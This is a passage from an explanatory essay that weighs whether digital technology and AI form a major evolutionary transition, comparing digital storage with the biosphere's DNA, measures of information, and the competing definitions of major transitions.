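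Proponents of the superorganism idea point to existing mixtures of biology and technology, such as cochlear implants, aircraft autopilots and automated share trading. They add that one in three American marriages begins online, so algorithms already have a role in human reproduction. Human brains may also be near their evolutionary limit, so merging with machines could be one way to extend human thought. But the children of couples who met through a dating site inherit none of its code. These examples show how much people rely on digital technology, and a superorganism would need much more than reliance.

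The three researchers are inconsistent about when the transition happens. They write in their abstract that technology "will result" in a transition, but in their conclusion they write that people are already in the midst of one. Hilbert went further in *Our Cyborg Future*, an article about the research, saying that the merging of humans with the digital world had "passed the point of no return".

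The best evidence that something has already happened is the shift to digital storage. By one estimate, less than 1 percent of the information that people stored with technology was digital in the mid-1980s, and more than 99 percent was by 2016. A transition of that kind could be complete without displacing genes or merging people into a single organism. Language did neither when it gave humans a second inheritance system.

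## What comparisons of digital and genomic information measure

Gillings and colleagues used two quantities to forecast that digital data will rival all the DNA on Earth in about 110 years, and they added a third for comparison.

The world's digital storage in 2014 was about 5 zettabytes (5 × 10²¹ bytes). This figure extends a series from *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), which tracked 60 analog and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the DNA in all cells on Earth at 5.3 × 10³⁷ letters. DNA has four letters, so each takes two bits, and the total is 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. The comparison uses one genome for every living person, which comes to about 10¹⁹ bytes for 7.2 billion people at 6.2 billion letters each.

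Digital storage in 2014 was therefore about 500 times larger than the figure for humans, but about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ times smaller than the figure for the biosphere. Yet the abstract of the 2016 paper describes digital information as having reached "a similar magnitude" to information in the biosphere. That is wrong by the paper's own numbers, and only its forecast can be defended.

### How to count the DNA on Earth

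For each group of organisms, Landenmark and colleagues multiplied the number of cells by an average genome size. Bacteria and archaea have about 5 × 10³⁰ cells with 3.2 million letters each, or 1.6 × 10³⁷ letters. For plants, they converted four published estimates of total plant mass into a number of cells and assumed 5.96 billion letters per cell, the average in a database of plant genomes. The result is 3.6 × 10³⁷ letters, about two-thirds of the total for all organisms. Everything else, including animals and viruses, adds less than 2 percent.

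The stated uncertainty is large, at ±3.6 × 10³⁷. Landenmark and colleagues call their total a lower bound because they assumed one genome copy per cell for everything except animals, though many plants and bacteria carry several.

The estimate may also be too high. Much of a tree is wood, and most wood cells are dead and have lost their DNA. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* treats 90 percent of plant carbon as non-living wood. The count of bacteria and archaea may be too high as well, since *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (Lingam, Frank and Balbi, 2023) starts from 1.2 × 10³⁰ cells. Both changes together reduce the total to about 8 × 10³⁶ letters, roughly a sixth of the original.

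A sixfold error hardly affects the forecast, which depends far more on the growth rate. If digital storage doubles every two and a half years, the error shifts the forecast by less than seven years.

### Redoing the crossing date

The time digital storage would take to catch up is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A gap of 2.6 × 10¹⁵ is a little over 51 doublings. Gillings and colleagues give both a doubling time of about 2.5 years and a growth rate of 30 to 38 percent a year, but only growth of 38 percent produces their estimate of 110 years.

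| Starting point | Growth per year | Years to catch up | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 zettabytes in 2014 | 38% | 110 | 2124 |
| 5 zettabytes in 2014 | 32% (doubling every 2.5 years) | 128 | 2142 |
| 5 zettabytes in 2014 | 30% | 135 | 2149 |
| 5 zettabytes in 2014 | 23% (Hilbert and López) | 172 | 2186 |
| 9.3 zettabytes in 2023 | 15.6% (IDC forecast) | 241 | 2264 |

The 23 percent in the fourth row is the annual growth rate that Hilbert and López actually reported for stored information between 1986 and 2007. They put the 2007 total at 2.9 × 10²⁰ bytes, assuming all of it was compressed as far as possible. To reach 5 zettabytes by 2014, that total would have had to grow by about 50 percent a year.

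Later industry counts also make the 2014 figure look high. The market research firm IDC put the world's installed storage at 6.7 zettabytes in 2020, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC* (2021). Five zettabytes in 2014, growing at 30 percent a year, would have reached 24 by then. A storage-industry forecast by Monroe (2024) shows the active installed base passing one zettabyte only in 2016. These counts don't all cover the same equipment, so they can't establish the true figure.

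The last row uses more recent IDC figures, which Warbiany presented for the disk maker Western Digital in *HDD Is The Backbone Of The Data Center* (2025). IDC estimated 9.3 zettabytes of installed capacity in 2023 and forecast 19.2 for 2028. At that growth rate, digital storage would match the biosphere's DNA in about 2264, some 140 years later than Gillings and colleagues expected. IDC has overestimated capacity before, when it forecast in 2019 that the 2023 figure would be 11.7 zettabytes, as I-Connect007 reported in *Installed Base of Storage Capacity More Than Doubling by 2023* (2019).

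Most discussions of the "data explosion" use a much larger number, the amount of data generated. In *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, IDC's chief executive, Larini (2026), reported that the world generated 6.9 petabytes (6.9 × 10¹⁵ bytes) of data every second in 2025 and said he expected 17.1 petabytes a second in 2029. The 2025 rate comes to about 218 zettabytes a year, many times more than all the world's devices could hold. Very little of this data is kept. IDC found that less than 2 percent of the new data of 2020 survived into 2021. The DNA figure is the amount that exists at one moment, so the fair comparison is with digital storage.

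Growth could speed up again. In the IBM presentation *Data Storage Trends*, Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026) report that flash memory shipments grew by 32 percent a year between 2012 and 2025, while hard disk shipments grew by 12 percent. If both rates continued, flash would come to dominate, and total growth would approach 32 percent. Growth at that rate from 9.3 zettabytes in 2023 would bring the crossing back to around 2150. But Monroe expects growth above 25 percent a year not to be feasible after 2030.

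All these dates also assume that digital storage can keep growing. A 30-terabyte hard disk weighs about 700 grams, so enough of them to hold 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes would weigh about 3 × 10²³ kilograms, four times as much as the Moon. Landenmark and colleagues estimate that all the DNA on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹³ kilograms. Digital storage therefore cannot catch up without a medium vastly denser than disk. DNA itself is an obvious candidate, but Lauhoff and Shahidi describe DNA storage as slow and expensive, and they see no viable alternative to tape, disk and flash within ten years.

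### Rates of transmission

Lingam and colleagues compared how fast living things and machines send information to one another. For the biosphere, they considered only bacteria and archaea in biofilms, the slimy layers where perhaps 40 to 80 percent of such cells live. They multiplied four quantities:

- 7 × 10²⁹ cells;
- six neighbours with which each cell can communicate;
- a fraction of 0.004 communicating at any moment (40 percent of cells active, and signalling 1 percent of the time);
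- 10⁻⁴ bits a second between each communicating pair.

The estimated rate for the biosphere is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ bits a second. For the technosphere, the worldwide system of human technology, the estimate is based on Internet traffic, which in 2017 was 3.8 × 10¹⁴ bits a second and growing by about 26 percent a year. In 2022 the biosphere's rate was still about a billion times higher. If traffic kept growing at the same rate, it would overtake the biosphere in about 2113.

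The last two quantities in the list are the least certain. The rate of 10⁻⁴ bits a second comes from bacteria that researchers engineered to carry messages, and other work on the same species found rates near 10⁻². Nobody has measured the 1 percent. But because growth is exponential, a hundredfold error would move the date by only 20 years.

A harder problem is that the two figures measure different things. The bacterial figure is for mutual information, which is how much a signal reduces the receiver's uncertainty. The Internet figure counts every bit that crosses the network, whether or not the receiver learns anything from it. If a million households stream the same film, it counts the film a million times. Measuring the Internet by mutual information too would probably make the crossing date later.

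Comparisons of computing power vary just as widely. Landenmark and colleagues calculated that cells would carry out about 10³⁹ operations a second if they read all of the world's DNA at once, at 30 letters a second. Lingam and colleagues cite a projection of 10²³ calculations a second for all computers in 2030. But cells read only part of their DNA at any time, and reading a letter is a different kind of operation from multiplying two numbers.

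Gillings and colleagues made the opposite comparison, pointing out that in 2007 the world's computers already performed more operations a second than one human brain. According to Hilbert and López, those computers matched the maximum number of nerve impulses a second in 64 brains, at a time when the world had more than six billion people.

### Why the counts mislead

Like the brain figures, which can count one brain or all of them, the DNA figures depend on what is counted. The human comparison counts one genome per person, but the biosphere comparison counts one per cell. A human body has trillions of cells, and most kinds contain the whole genome. In a passage reprinted in Mother Jones' *technological brain grows* (2011), Hilbert and López estimated that one adult's DNA holds about 10²³ bits, compared with 2.4 × 10²¹ bits in all the world's storage devices in 2007. The 2016 paper cites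 the same study as showing that digital storage vastly exceeds the DNA of one adult, but the study found the reverse. Even 5 zettabytes is 4 × 10²² bits, less than half of one adult's DNA.

If the human comparison counted every cell, the DNA of 7.2 billion people would total about 9 × 10³¹ bytes. Humanity's DNA would then contain 18 billion times as many bytes as digital storage did in 2014, instead of one five-hundredth as many.

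Almost all of that DNA is repetition, since neighboring skin cells carry virtually the same sequence. Landenmark and colleagues knew this but chose to treat every letter as unique information. They argued that even identical organisms interact differently with their surroundings, that most species need a minimum number of individuals to survive, and that surplus copies resemble computer backups. These are good reasons to care how many organisms there are, but they don't show that a second copy of a genome contains anything the first lacks.

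Suppose instead that a library kept one genome from each species. Farnsworth, Nelson and Gershenson (2012), in *Living is information processing*, cite an estimate of 8.7 million species with complex cells and 6 million species of prokaryotes. At a generous 5 billion letters per complex species, the library would take up about 11 petabytes. At the rate Larini reported, the world generates that much data in under two seconds. There may be far more than 6 million microbial species, but even a trillion would add less than one exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes), a tiny fraction of the world's digital storage.

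The library would leave out the variation within each species, which evolution needs, so it understates life's information, while counting every cell overstates it. Depending on which copies are counted, the comparison can favour digital or genomic information by many orders of magnitude.

Genome size is also a poor guide to how much a genome does. In the middle of the twentieth century, biologists noticed that it has little relation to an organism's complexity, a puzzle known as the C-value paradox (the C-value is the amount of DNA in one set of chromosomes). The largest animal genomes known in 2016 belong to lungfish and have about 129 billion letters, around 40 times as many as one set of human chromosomes, but lungfish are not thought to be 40 times as complex as people. Much of the difference comes from stretches of DNA that copied themselves around the genome. Landenmark and colleagues'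 method counts these copies as additional information, so a forest would gain information by this measure if its trees were replaced by similar trees with more repetitive DNA.

Finally, capacity differs from content, since an empty disk has the same capacity as a full one. IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025) separates installed capacity from stored data and free space. Likewise, DNA can hold at most two bits per letter, but real genomes contain less because parts of them are predictable. Measuring content requires a definition of information, and at least three are in use.

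### Three measures of information

Shannon information measures how unpredictable a message is. A symbol with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, and the information per symbol of a source is the average over all its symbols. Four equally likely letters carry two bits each. If one letter appeared 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time, the average would be about a quarter of a bit. The amount of information depends on what the receiver already expects, not on whether the message is useful.

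Compressed length, which theorists call algorithmic information, is the length of the shortest program that reproduces a particular file exactly. A very short program can print a billion repetitions of the letter A, but a billion letters chosen at random almost certainly have no program much shorter than the letters themselves. Extra copies of a text add almost nothing to the compressed length, because the program only needs an instruction to print the text again. No general method can find the shortest program, so in practice people run compression software, which gives an upper limit on the compressed length.

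Functional information is the information that affects what something does. Farnsworth and colleagues give the example of two metal keys that differ in tiny details but open the same lock. The keys' functional information is in the shape that fits the lock, not in details such as scratches. In 2003 the biologist Jack Szostak proposed a way to measure functional information, based on the fraction of all possible sequences of a given length that can do a job at least as well as required. If one sequence in a million can do it, the functional information is log₂ of a million, or about 20 bits. The number depends on the job and how well it has to be done.

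A person's genome, with both sets of chromosomes, takes up 1.55 gigabytes at two bits a letter. Good DNA compressors can shrink the first set to perhaps 0.6 gigabytes, and the second set adds only a few megabytes because it is nearly identical to the first. One person's differences from a reference human genome also fit in a few megabytes. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection has preserved only around a tenth of the human genome. On that basis, its functional information is at most about 80 megabytes, and probably less, since many of the preserved letters could change without much effect.

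A two-hour film stored in a one-gigabyte file would take up about a terabyte in uncompressed high definition. Video software removes the other 99.9 percent by predicting each frame from its neighbours and discarding detail that viewers rarely notice. The remaining data is so unpredictable that ordinary compression software can hardly shrink it, so its compressed length is probably close to the full gigabyte. Scenes with rain or confetti take up a lot of that space, because the software can't easily predict where each drop or scrap will be. The functional information depends on what the viewer wants from the film. A blurrier file a fraction of the size would be enough to follow the story, and the dialogue alone needs only about 100 kilobytes of subtitles.

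An AI model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training that determine its responses. A model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, fills 140 gigabytes. It takes up the same space before training, when it can't do anything useful and its weights are usually random numbers from a generator. Compression software would barely shrink these numbers, but a short program could reproduce them all from the generator's starting value, so their true compressed length might be a few kilobytes.

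Training changes the weights but not the size of the file. In principle, a program could recreate the trained weights by repeating the whole training run, provided that the hardware did the arithmetic identically. This saves no space for a large language model, because the training text is usually bigger than the weights. But a program that learned Go purely by playing against itself could be recreated from the rules, the training code and the random starting values, which could be far smaller than the finished weights. Engineers often round weights to four bits each and lose little of the model's ability, so the functional information of the 140-gigabyte model is at most about 35 gigabytes for roughly the same performance, and could be much lower.

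| | Shannon information, at most | Compressed length | Functional information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's genome | 1.55 GB | About 0.6 GB | At most about 80 MB |
| Two-hour film | 1 GB | Probably close to 1 GB | From 100 KB up to 1 GB, depending on its purpose |
| Trained model, 70 billion weights | 140 GB | At most 140 GB, true value unknown | At most about 35 GB |

The last column can't show which of the three contains the most functional information, because its entries are mostly upper limits and each refers to a different job. Building a body and answering questions have no common standard of success, so nobody can yet add up the functional information in the world's computers and compare it with the total for living things.

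### What a defender can still claim

The most secure claim is that the gap between digital and genomic information is closing. In USC Annenberg's *Ph.D. student calculates how much information is in the world*, Hilbert said that the natural world "remains fairly constant" while technological capacity grows exponentially. The amount of DNA on Earth is unlikely to change much in a century, while digital storage roughly doubles every five years even on IDC's slower figures. These trends don't establish when the gap will close, and whether it ever closes completely depends on a storage medium that does not yet exist in usable form.

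A defender can also compare distinct content instead of counting the DNA in every cell. According to Larini, only about one-tenth of the data that people and machines generate is original. If the same was true of stored data, the world's storage in 2023 could still have held tens of thousands of times more original material than a library with one genome from every known or estimated species. That capacity is an achievement of digital technology, but most of the material would be things like security footage and holiday photographs, which do much less than a genome.

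The best defence of digital technology as a possible major transition is that volume of information was never the criterion. Lingam and colleagues also estimated how much information people exchange by talking. If eight billion people each speak to ten others for a tenth of the time at 39 bits a second, they exchange about 3 × 10¹¹ bits a second. That is more than 12 orders of magnitude below the team's figure for bacteria, yet Maynard Smith and Szathmáry list language as a major transition because it is a new inheritance system. Digital technology could qualify in the same way even if its total never came close to the biosphere's.

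## Whether the major transitions are one kind of event

Language is a precedent for digital technology only if language counts as a major transition. Many biologists would remove it from the 1995 list of transitions because they think the list mixes different kinds of event. Their argument matters for AI because each way of revising the list sets a different test for new candidates.

McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, argue that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list of transitions lacks theoretical unity. If there really is an order that runs from bacteria through fish and reptiles to people, they reason, something must increase along it, and they ask whether it might be intelligence, energy use or fitness. A list of transitions has theoretical unity, in their terms, if some such property links its members.

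Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, agrees with them and compares the problem to classifying Pluto. Astronomers had discovered more than a thousand bodies beyond Neptune, all of which would have counted as planets under the old classification. In 2006 they adopted a definition that excluded both these bodies and Pluto. Such bodies formed differently from planets, so including them would have spoiled generalisations such as that rocky planets form nearer their star than gas giants do. Herron thinks biologists should shorten their list of major transitions for the same reason.

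### What the entries have in common

Most of the transitions on the 1995 list involved a loss of independent replication, but the genetic code and language did not. Herron notes in the blog series *Time for a revision?* that nobody thinks independently replicating words once combined into paragraphs that replicate as wholes. The genetic code and language both introduced a new way of transmitting information, but this feature is largely independent of the others, so accepting it as an alternative criterion admits events that have little else in common with the rest of the list.

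Szathmáry's defence starts from the premise that anything that evolves must multiply, and its offspring must inherit its variations. A transition can change either process, so in his view the two halves of the theory come from one idea. His revised table has a column for each kind of change, and he fills in both for all seven transitions. Okasha, a philosopher of biology, describes this as a claim that the two kinds of change are separate in principle but closely linked in fact.

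Some of the entries look forced. For animal colonies, the new kind of information is signalling and social learning, but songbirds learn songs from one another without forming colonies with sterile castes. Okasha would define a major transition as the evolution of a higher-level unit. Herron reads a 2019 paper that Szathmáry co-wrote as a sign that he is moving towards this view, but Szathmáry's lecture slides from the same year kept both higher-level units and new kinds of information in the definition.

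The best argument for the narrower view is that it produces generalisations. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, compared the lineages in which cells have formed larger bodies. Cells became permanently dependent on the body only where daughter cells stay together after dividing, as in animals, plants and fungi. In cellular slime moulds, separate cells gather into a body when conditions are harsh, but can otherwise live alone for many generations. A biologist who finds this link between staying together and dependence in brown algae can expect it in fungi too. It is hard to think of a comparable generalisation that covers both fungi and the genetic code.

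### How the list changes with the definition

West and colleagues set two conditions for a major transition. The parts must no longer be able to replicate independently, and they must have so little conflict that the larger unit can be treated as having a single interest. They list social aphids, *Melipona* bees and humans as near misses. Social aphids fail the first condition because their queens can still breed without workers or soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another but have too much conflict. Humans fail both conditions, and in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) also doubts that humans qualify.

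Herron's only condition for a major transition is that it gives rise to a new population of evolutionary individuals, by which he means units of selection. He tests whether sex meets this condition using the most favourable case he can find, a kind of anglerfish in which the male can be half a million times smaller than the female. The male fuses to her permanently and shrinks to little more than a gonad. But the female often carries several males, and each would leave more offspring if he fertilised all her eggs. Because even these mates have divided interests, Herron concludes that mated pairs are poor candidates for individuals.

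The table shows which events count under four versions of the list. The third column follows West and colleagues and the last follows Herron.

| Event | 1995 list | 2015 revision | New individual with little conflict | Any new unit of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes grouped in protocells and chromosomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genetic code | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Complex cells | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
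| Plastids | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | No | No | No |
| Multicellular organisms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Animal societies with non-reproductive castes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Close partnerships between species, such as lichens | No | As "limited" transitions | Some | Some |
| Colonial animals, such as the Portuguese man o' war | No | No | No | Yes |
| Language | Yes | Yes | No | No |
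| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | No | No | No | No |

Four events qualify as major transitions under every definition. Language qualifies only in the two columns whose definitions include changes in information, so anyone who uses it as a precedent for digital technology must also defend the broader definition.

Herron's list is shorter than the 1995 one in some places and far longer in others, because he counts every new unit of selection, even if it had little effect on later evolution. The philosophers O'Malley and Powell object in *Problems with major transitions* that this would admit thousands, perhaps millions, of symbioses, most of which explain little about life in general. Herron prefers the larger sample. He argues that if transitions must be important to count, nobody can ask why some led to many new forms while others led to almost none. He adds, much as Szathmáry does, that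 nobody can yet judge how important a recent transition will be. This is a problem for the claim that AI is a major transition because it will change the world.

### Oxygen

Photosynthesis that splits water and releases oxygen fails every test in the table. It produced no new kind of individual or heredity. But *Evolution of Oxygenic Photosynthesis* calls it the most important metabolic innovation in Earth's history. Earlier microbes that made their own food depended on scarce chemicals from rocks and vents. Once microbes could use sunlight and water instead, life had far more energy, and the oxygen they gave off permanently changed the atmosphere and oceans. That oxygen also made possible the respiration animals rely on.

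O'Malley and Powell first raised this omission in a 2016 paper. They think a theory of major transitions should answer what they call the Big Question of how life came to have its present large-scale organisation. New levels of individual are one part of the answer and changes in metabolism are another. O'Malley and Powell would accept a less unified theory if it explained more. Herron replies that a category broad enough to include multicellularity, photosynthesis and nervous systems would be as broad as evolutionary biology itself. He also notes that, despite the title of their book, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry never meant to list the most important events. They deliberately left out flight and vision, for example.

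The two sides are partly pursuing different projects, and both are reasonable. But O'Malley and Powell also make a point that is harder to set aside. Multicellularity evolved many times, while the complex cell seems to have arisen once. They argue that a general theory can describe repeated events but can capture a unique one only by ignoring much of what made it different. Herron answers that nobody knows the complex cell was a one-off, since something like it might have arisen later in another lineage. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone forecast what AI will do from past transitions. If several of the events on the list happened only once, the record is too thin to show what usually follows a transition.

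Robin, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information*, try to separate the usual major transitions from "major system transitions", which are large and apparently irreversible changes to whole ecosystems. They divide the usual transitions into fusions, in which reproducing things combine, and information leaps. An event can be a transition in one sense and not the other. Complex cells had appeared by perhaps 1.6 billion years ago but remained a minor part of a bacterial world for about a billion years, until large animals spread. So a widely accepted transition may have little effect on ecosystems for a long time. Conversely, AI could transform economies and ecosystems without being a fusion or an information leap.

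### The ladder

Critics also accuse the theory of progressivism, the belief that evolution climbs towards higher forms. O'Malley and Powell point out that the list begins with simple molecules and ends with human communication, and that Maynard Smith wrote in 1988 that human society was "the final level of complexity so far achieved". Herron's *Time for a revision?* defends him by citing a section of the 1995 book titled "The fallacy of progress", where Maynard Smith and Szathmáry describe the history of life as a branching tree. They thought bacteria were probably no more complex than two billion years ago. O'Malley and Powell knew of these disclaimers but think a list in that order will still encourage readers to see evolution as progress.

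A list of major transitions can look like a climb toward humans partly because of how it is put together. If a biologist starts with humans, works back through their ancestors and writes down each striking change, the list will always have this shape, because it leaves out the side branches. A list that started with an oak would include plastids and wood but not nervous systems, and one that started with a termite would end with the mound. Each list would be accurate, but its direction would depend on the species chosen as the starting point.

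This criticism applies much more strongly to some versions of the theory than to others. Adding plastids in 2015 weakened it slightly, because humans don't have them, and dropping language weakens it a lot more. Herron notes that most transitions in individuality did not lead to humans, and that aspen groves and ant colonies are among the top-ranked living things when ranked by how many levels are nested inside them. Some single-celled algae also rank high, because they are built from cells that swallowed cells that had swallowed others.

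Adding AI as the next rung repeats the mistake. Gillings and colleagues compare RNA, DNA, culture and digital code in successive columns. Most living things have never moved beyond DNA, and the fullest examples of culture come from one species. People chose this sequence by looking back along their own lineage, so it gives no reason to expect another step. The same kind of selection affects charts in which major historical events seem to come faster and faster.

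None of this counts against AI as a candidate. A biologist can ask whether AI meets a stated criterion without assuming that another transition had to follow language.

### A change in what can evolve

In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosophers Marta Halina and Colin Klein propose a third criterion, that a major transition lets descendants evolve in ways their ancestors could not. They apply this criterion to nervous systems. Barron, Halina and Klein distrust other researchers' proposals that the arrival of imagination, shared intentions or language was a transition, partly because people tend to pick out the abilities that make humans special.

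Barron, Halina and Klein have another objection, which is about causes. Suppose somebody says that language was a major transition because it made culture possible. Language can't have evolved for that reason, since natural selection doesn't favour a change for the good it will do distant descendants. If it evolved because it was useful at the time, it looks like any other adaptation. They get around this by looking at how information moves through a nervous system instead of at particular abilities, and they find five arrangements:

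- decentralised, as in the hydra, whose nerve net links sensing to movement locally and has no brain;
- centralised, as in flatworms, where a brain in the head combines the senses and sends commands to the body;
- recurrent, as in insects, where the results of processing loop back and affect earlier stages;
- laminated, as in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives, where several looping systems work on the same information in parallel;
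- reflective, as in humans, who can represent and alter the way their own thinking is organised.

The third arrangement shows how the explanation works. A brain without loops needs extra layers of cells for each extra stage of processing. A brain with loops can send a signal through the same cells again, which takes longer but saves tissue. Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy: the human brain is 2 percent of the body's mass but uses 20 percent of its daily energy. Loops could therefore have spread simply because they did an existing job with less energy. A signal that keeps circulating is also a form of memory, and it later allowed animals to learn connections between events separated in time, but the explanation doesn't depend on this benefit to descendants.

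A transition of this kind is hard to undo because the older arrangement can't easily support the newer abilities. Such transitions also don't rank animals from worse to better, and Barron, Halina and Klein call theirs "cumulative but not progressive". A nematode worm can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and a honeybee finds its way around after a few short learning flights.

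The criterion's weakness is that many changes affect what can evolve, and they do so by degrees. Oxygen plainly did, so the criterion could put photosynthesis back on the list. O'Malley and Powell reason similarly when they say that the first plastids changed the space of evolutionary possibilities and most later ones did not. Fish fins may qualify too, since they eventually became legs. Barron, Halina and Klein avoid this problem by considering only the organisation of nervous systems, but a theory of all life would need some other limit. Without one, it faces the complaint, which Okasha attributes to McShea and Simpson, that any event can be included if somebody thinks it important enough.

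### What each definition would require of AI

On the informational definition, AI would have to be part of a new way of passing variations from one generation to the next. Robin and colleagues come close to claiming this. They propose a new level of information, "dark information", which algorithms produce and which people can't reproduce without the technology. Their example is a face-recognition program, because people can check its answers but may be unable to follow how it reached them. They speculate that humans could be a preliminary step towards a transition that merges living and non-living things into one entity. But producing information would make a face-recognition program part of an inheritance system only if something copied what it had learned, including its particular quirks, into later programs.

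On the individuality definition, AI would bring about a major transition only if people and AI systems, or several AI systems, formed wholes that reproduce as wholes. How much the AI systems know makes no difference. West and colleagues would require these wholes to meet both of their conditions.

AI systems that evolved as a separate population fit this definition awkwardly. They would be, in Herron's words, a new population of evolutionary individuals, but he also describes such populations as arising through interactions among existing individuals. West and colleagues would presumably exclude them, because nothing that once reproduced alone would have become part of something larger. Such a population would be closer to a second origin of life than to the origin of animals.

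The evolvability definition requires a lineage and a structural change in it. The lineage might be human culture or a line of AI designs, and the answer could differ between them. Barron, Halina and Klein say their idea could apply to information-processing systems other than brains. They also point out that ordinary computers already have the capacity for reflection, since a program can alter its own code, though programs rarely do. That capacity therefore predates today's AI. Anyone defending AI as a major transition on this definition would have to show that AI systems use this capacity, or something like it, to reach designs that were previously inaccessible, and that later systems build on those designs.

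O'Malley and Powell's Big Question would shift the focus to energy and materials. To count as a major transition, AI would need to change the large-scale organisation of life, as oxygen did. Whether anything in a computer reproduces would be secondary.

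## Digital technology and AI tested against the transition criteria

The three features that recur in Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's transitions, though not in every one, are a new way of transmitting information, the loss of independent replication, and division of labour. But "digital technology" is too vague to check against any of them until somebody says which thing has supposedly made the transition. There are at least four candidates:

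- the stock of digital data, which means every file on every device;
- a family of AI models, which means one trained model and the versions that developers make by training it further;
- human society together with its computer networks;
- a firm run largely by AI, in which software would set prices, order supplies and choose whom to hire.

Companies already give software some of these jobs, but a firm that handed over nearly all of them is still mostly a thought experiment.

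### A new way of transmitting information

All four candidates rely on digital copying, which is fast and very accurate. Their main difficulty is that language came first. In *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016) agree with Szathmáry that language is an unlimited inheritance system. Writing later allowed a message to outlast its author, and printing made matching copies cheap. Both greatly improved speed, reach or accuracy, but neither is on the 1995 or 2015 list of major transitions. Powers and colleagues also leave them out of their four steps in the human transition (the hunter-gatherer way of life, language, farming and the state).

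Digital storage looks like another improvement of the same kind. Gillings and colleagues stress how quickly it arrived. About 4,500 years passed between writing and the printing press, while people converted nearly all their stored information to digital form in less than 30. But language counts as a major transition for reasons other than how quickly it arrived.

Printing could in principle have transmitted even an AI model. A model with 70 billion weights, printed at four characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page, would fill about 93 million pages. Someone could store the pages for a century, then type them into a computer and get the same model back.

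The best reply to this objection is that the printed model wouldn't do anything. A recipe needs a cook to follow it and a statute needs a judge to apply it, but program code and model weights take effect as soon as a machine runs them, whether or not anybody has read them.

Copying a program is closer to genetic inheritance than to cultural learning. A child passively receives a physical copy of its parents' genes, as Waring and Wood (2021) describe in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*. An apprentice potter, by contrast, can't copy her teacher's memory, so she watches his hands, works out what he must know, and decides whether to imitate him or someone else. When a program is copied, the new machine gets the same stored instructions as the old one and carries them out, with no learner in between to misunderstand or improve them.

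Unlike ordinary code, model weights can hold skills that nobody has put into words. Engineers who train a model to transcribe speech could not write out the rules it follows. People have always passed on such skills by demonstration, and each learner had to practise from the beginning, whereas a model is trained once and every copy has the skill.

The reply has two problems. Machines were following copied instructions long before computers. From the early nineteenth century, punched cards controlled which threads a Jacquard loom lifted, and a weaver who copied the cards got the same cloth. But the cards could control only weaving, while a computer can carry out any procedure somebody can program. If this generality makes the difference, the change came with the general-purpose computer, decades before today's AI.

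The reply also covers only part of the stock of digital data. Most photographs, films and emails still need a person to look at them, so they are older kinds of message in a new medium. Programs and AI models are much better candidates for a new inheritance system than digital data as a whole.

### Dependence and independent reproduction

Losing the ability to reproduce independently is the kind of loss that marks a transition in individuality. A mitochondrion, for example, can't reproduce outside its cell. Humans don't depend on computer networks in this way. If every network failed tomorrow and stayed down for a year, payments, deliveries and hospitals would be in chaos and a great many people might die, but the survivors could still have children.

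People depended on one another long before digital networks. Powers and colleagues note that hunter-gatherers can usually make their own tools but need others to share food with them. In large modern societies, people get nearly everything they need from strangers and may not know how to make any piece of technology from start to finish. Yohay Carmel, in *Human societal development*, counts this kind of inseparability as one sign that a society is becoming an individual. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, accepts that inseparability may be important but argues that a society can become thoroughly interdependent without becoming something that reproduces.

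Medicine comes closer than networks to ending independent reproduction. Waring and Wood give the example of Caesarean sections, which save mothers and babies from dying in childbirth. This slightly relaxes natural selection, so a daughter born by Caesarean is slightly more likely to need one herself. Some couples also have children only through in vitro fertilisation and a surrogate mother. If such trends continued long enough, human births could come to depend on hospitals. But the Caesarean effect is small, most births still don't require surgery, and a hospital is not an AI system. Rainey describes a more direct tie between AI and reproduction, in which a child's AI device would inherit algorithms from the parents' devices.

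Digital data and AI models did not start out able to replicate independently, so they have no original independence to lose. Photographs do not copy themselves, and AI models have nearly always needed people to supply the machines and start the copying. Barricelli's numbers were similar in that they could not multiply alone, even at the beginning.

If an AI-run firm rents its AI from a developer, its competitors probably use the same model. If the firm went bankrupt, the developer would run almost as many copies of the model as before. A mitochondrion, by contrast, dies if its cell dies, which gives the two a common interest. A firm that trained its own model and kept it private would be closer to the biological case, but its human employees could still resign, and even those who stayed would reproduce independently of the firm.

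### Division of labour

Biologists look at how many specialised types a group has and whether its members can change roles. McShea compares *Atta* ants, which have four castes, with ants that have none, and points out that a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell.

People and AI systems already divide up a lot of work. AI systems draft text, write programs and answer customers' questions, while people usually decide what they want done and take responsibility for the result. But an office can give a task to an AI system one day and return it to a person the next, and the usual division changes whenever the models improve. This specialisation is useful but far less permanent than that of a liver cell.

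McShea's comments on human hierarchies suggest that putting AI systems in command would not bring a transition nearer. Captains command sergeants, but sergeants are not parts of captains in the way that cells are parts of a body. Similarly, an AI manager with a thousand human staff would change who has power in the firm without making the firm an organism.

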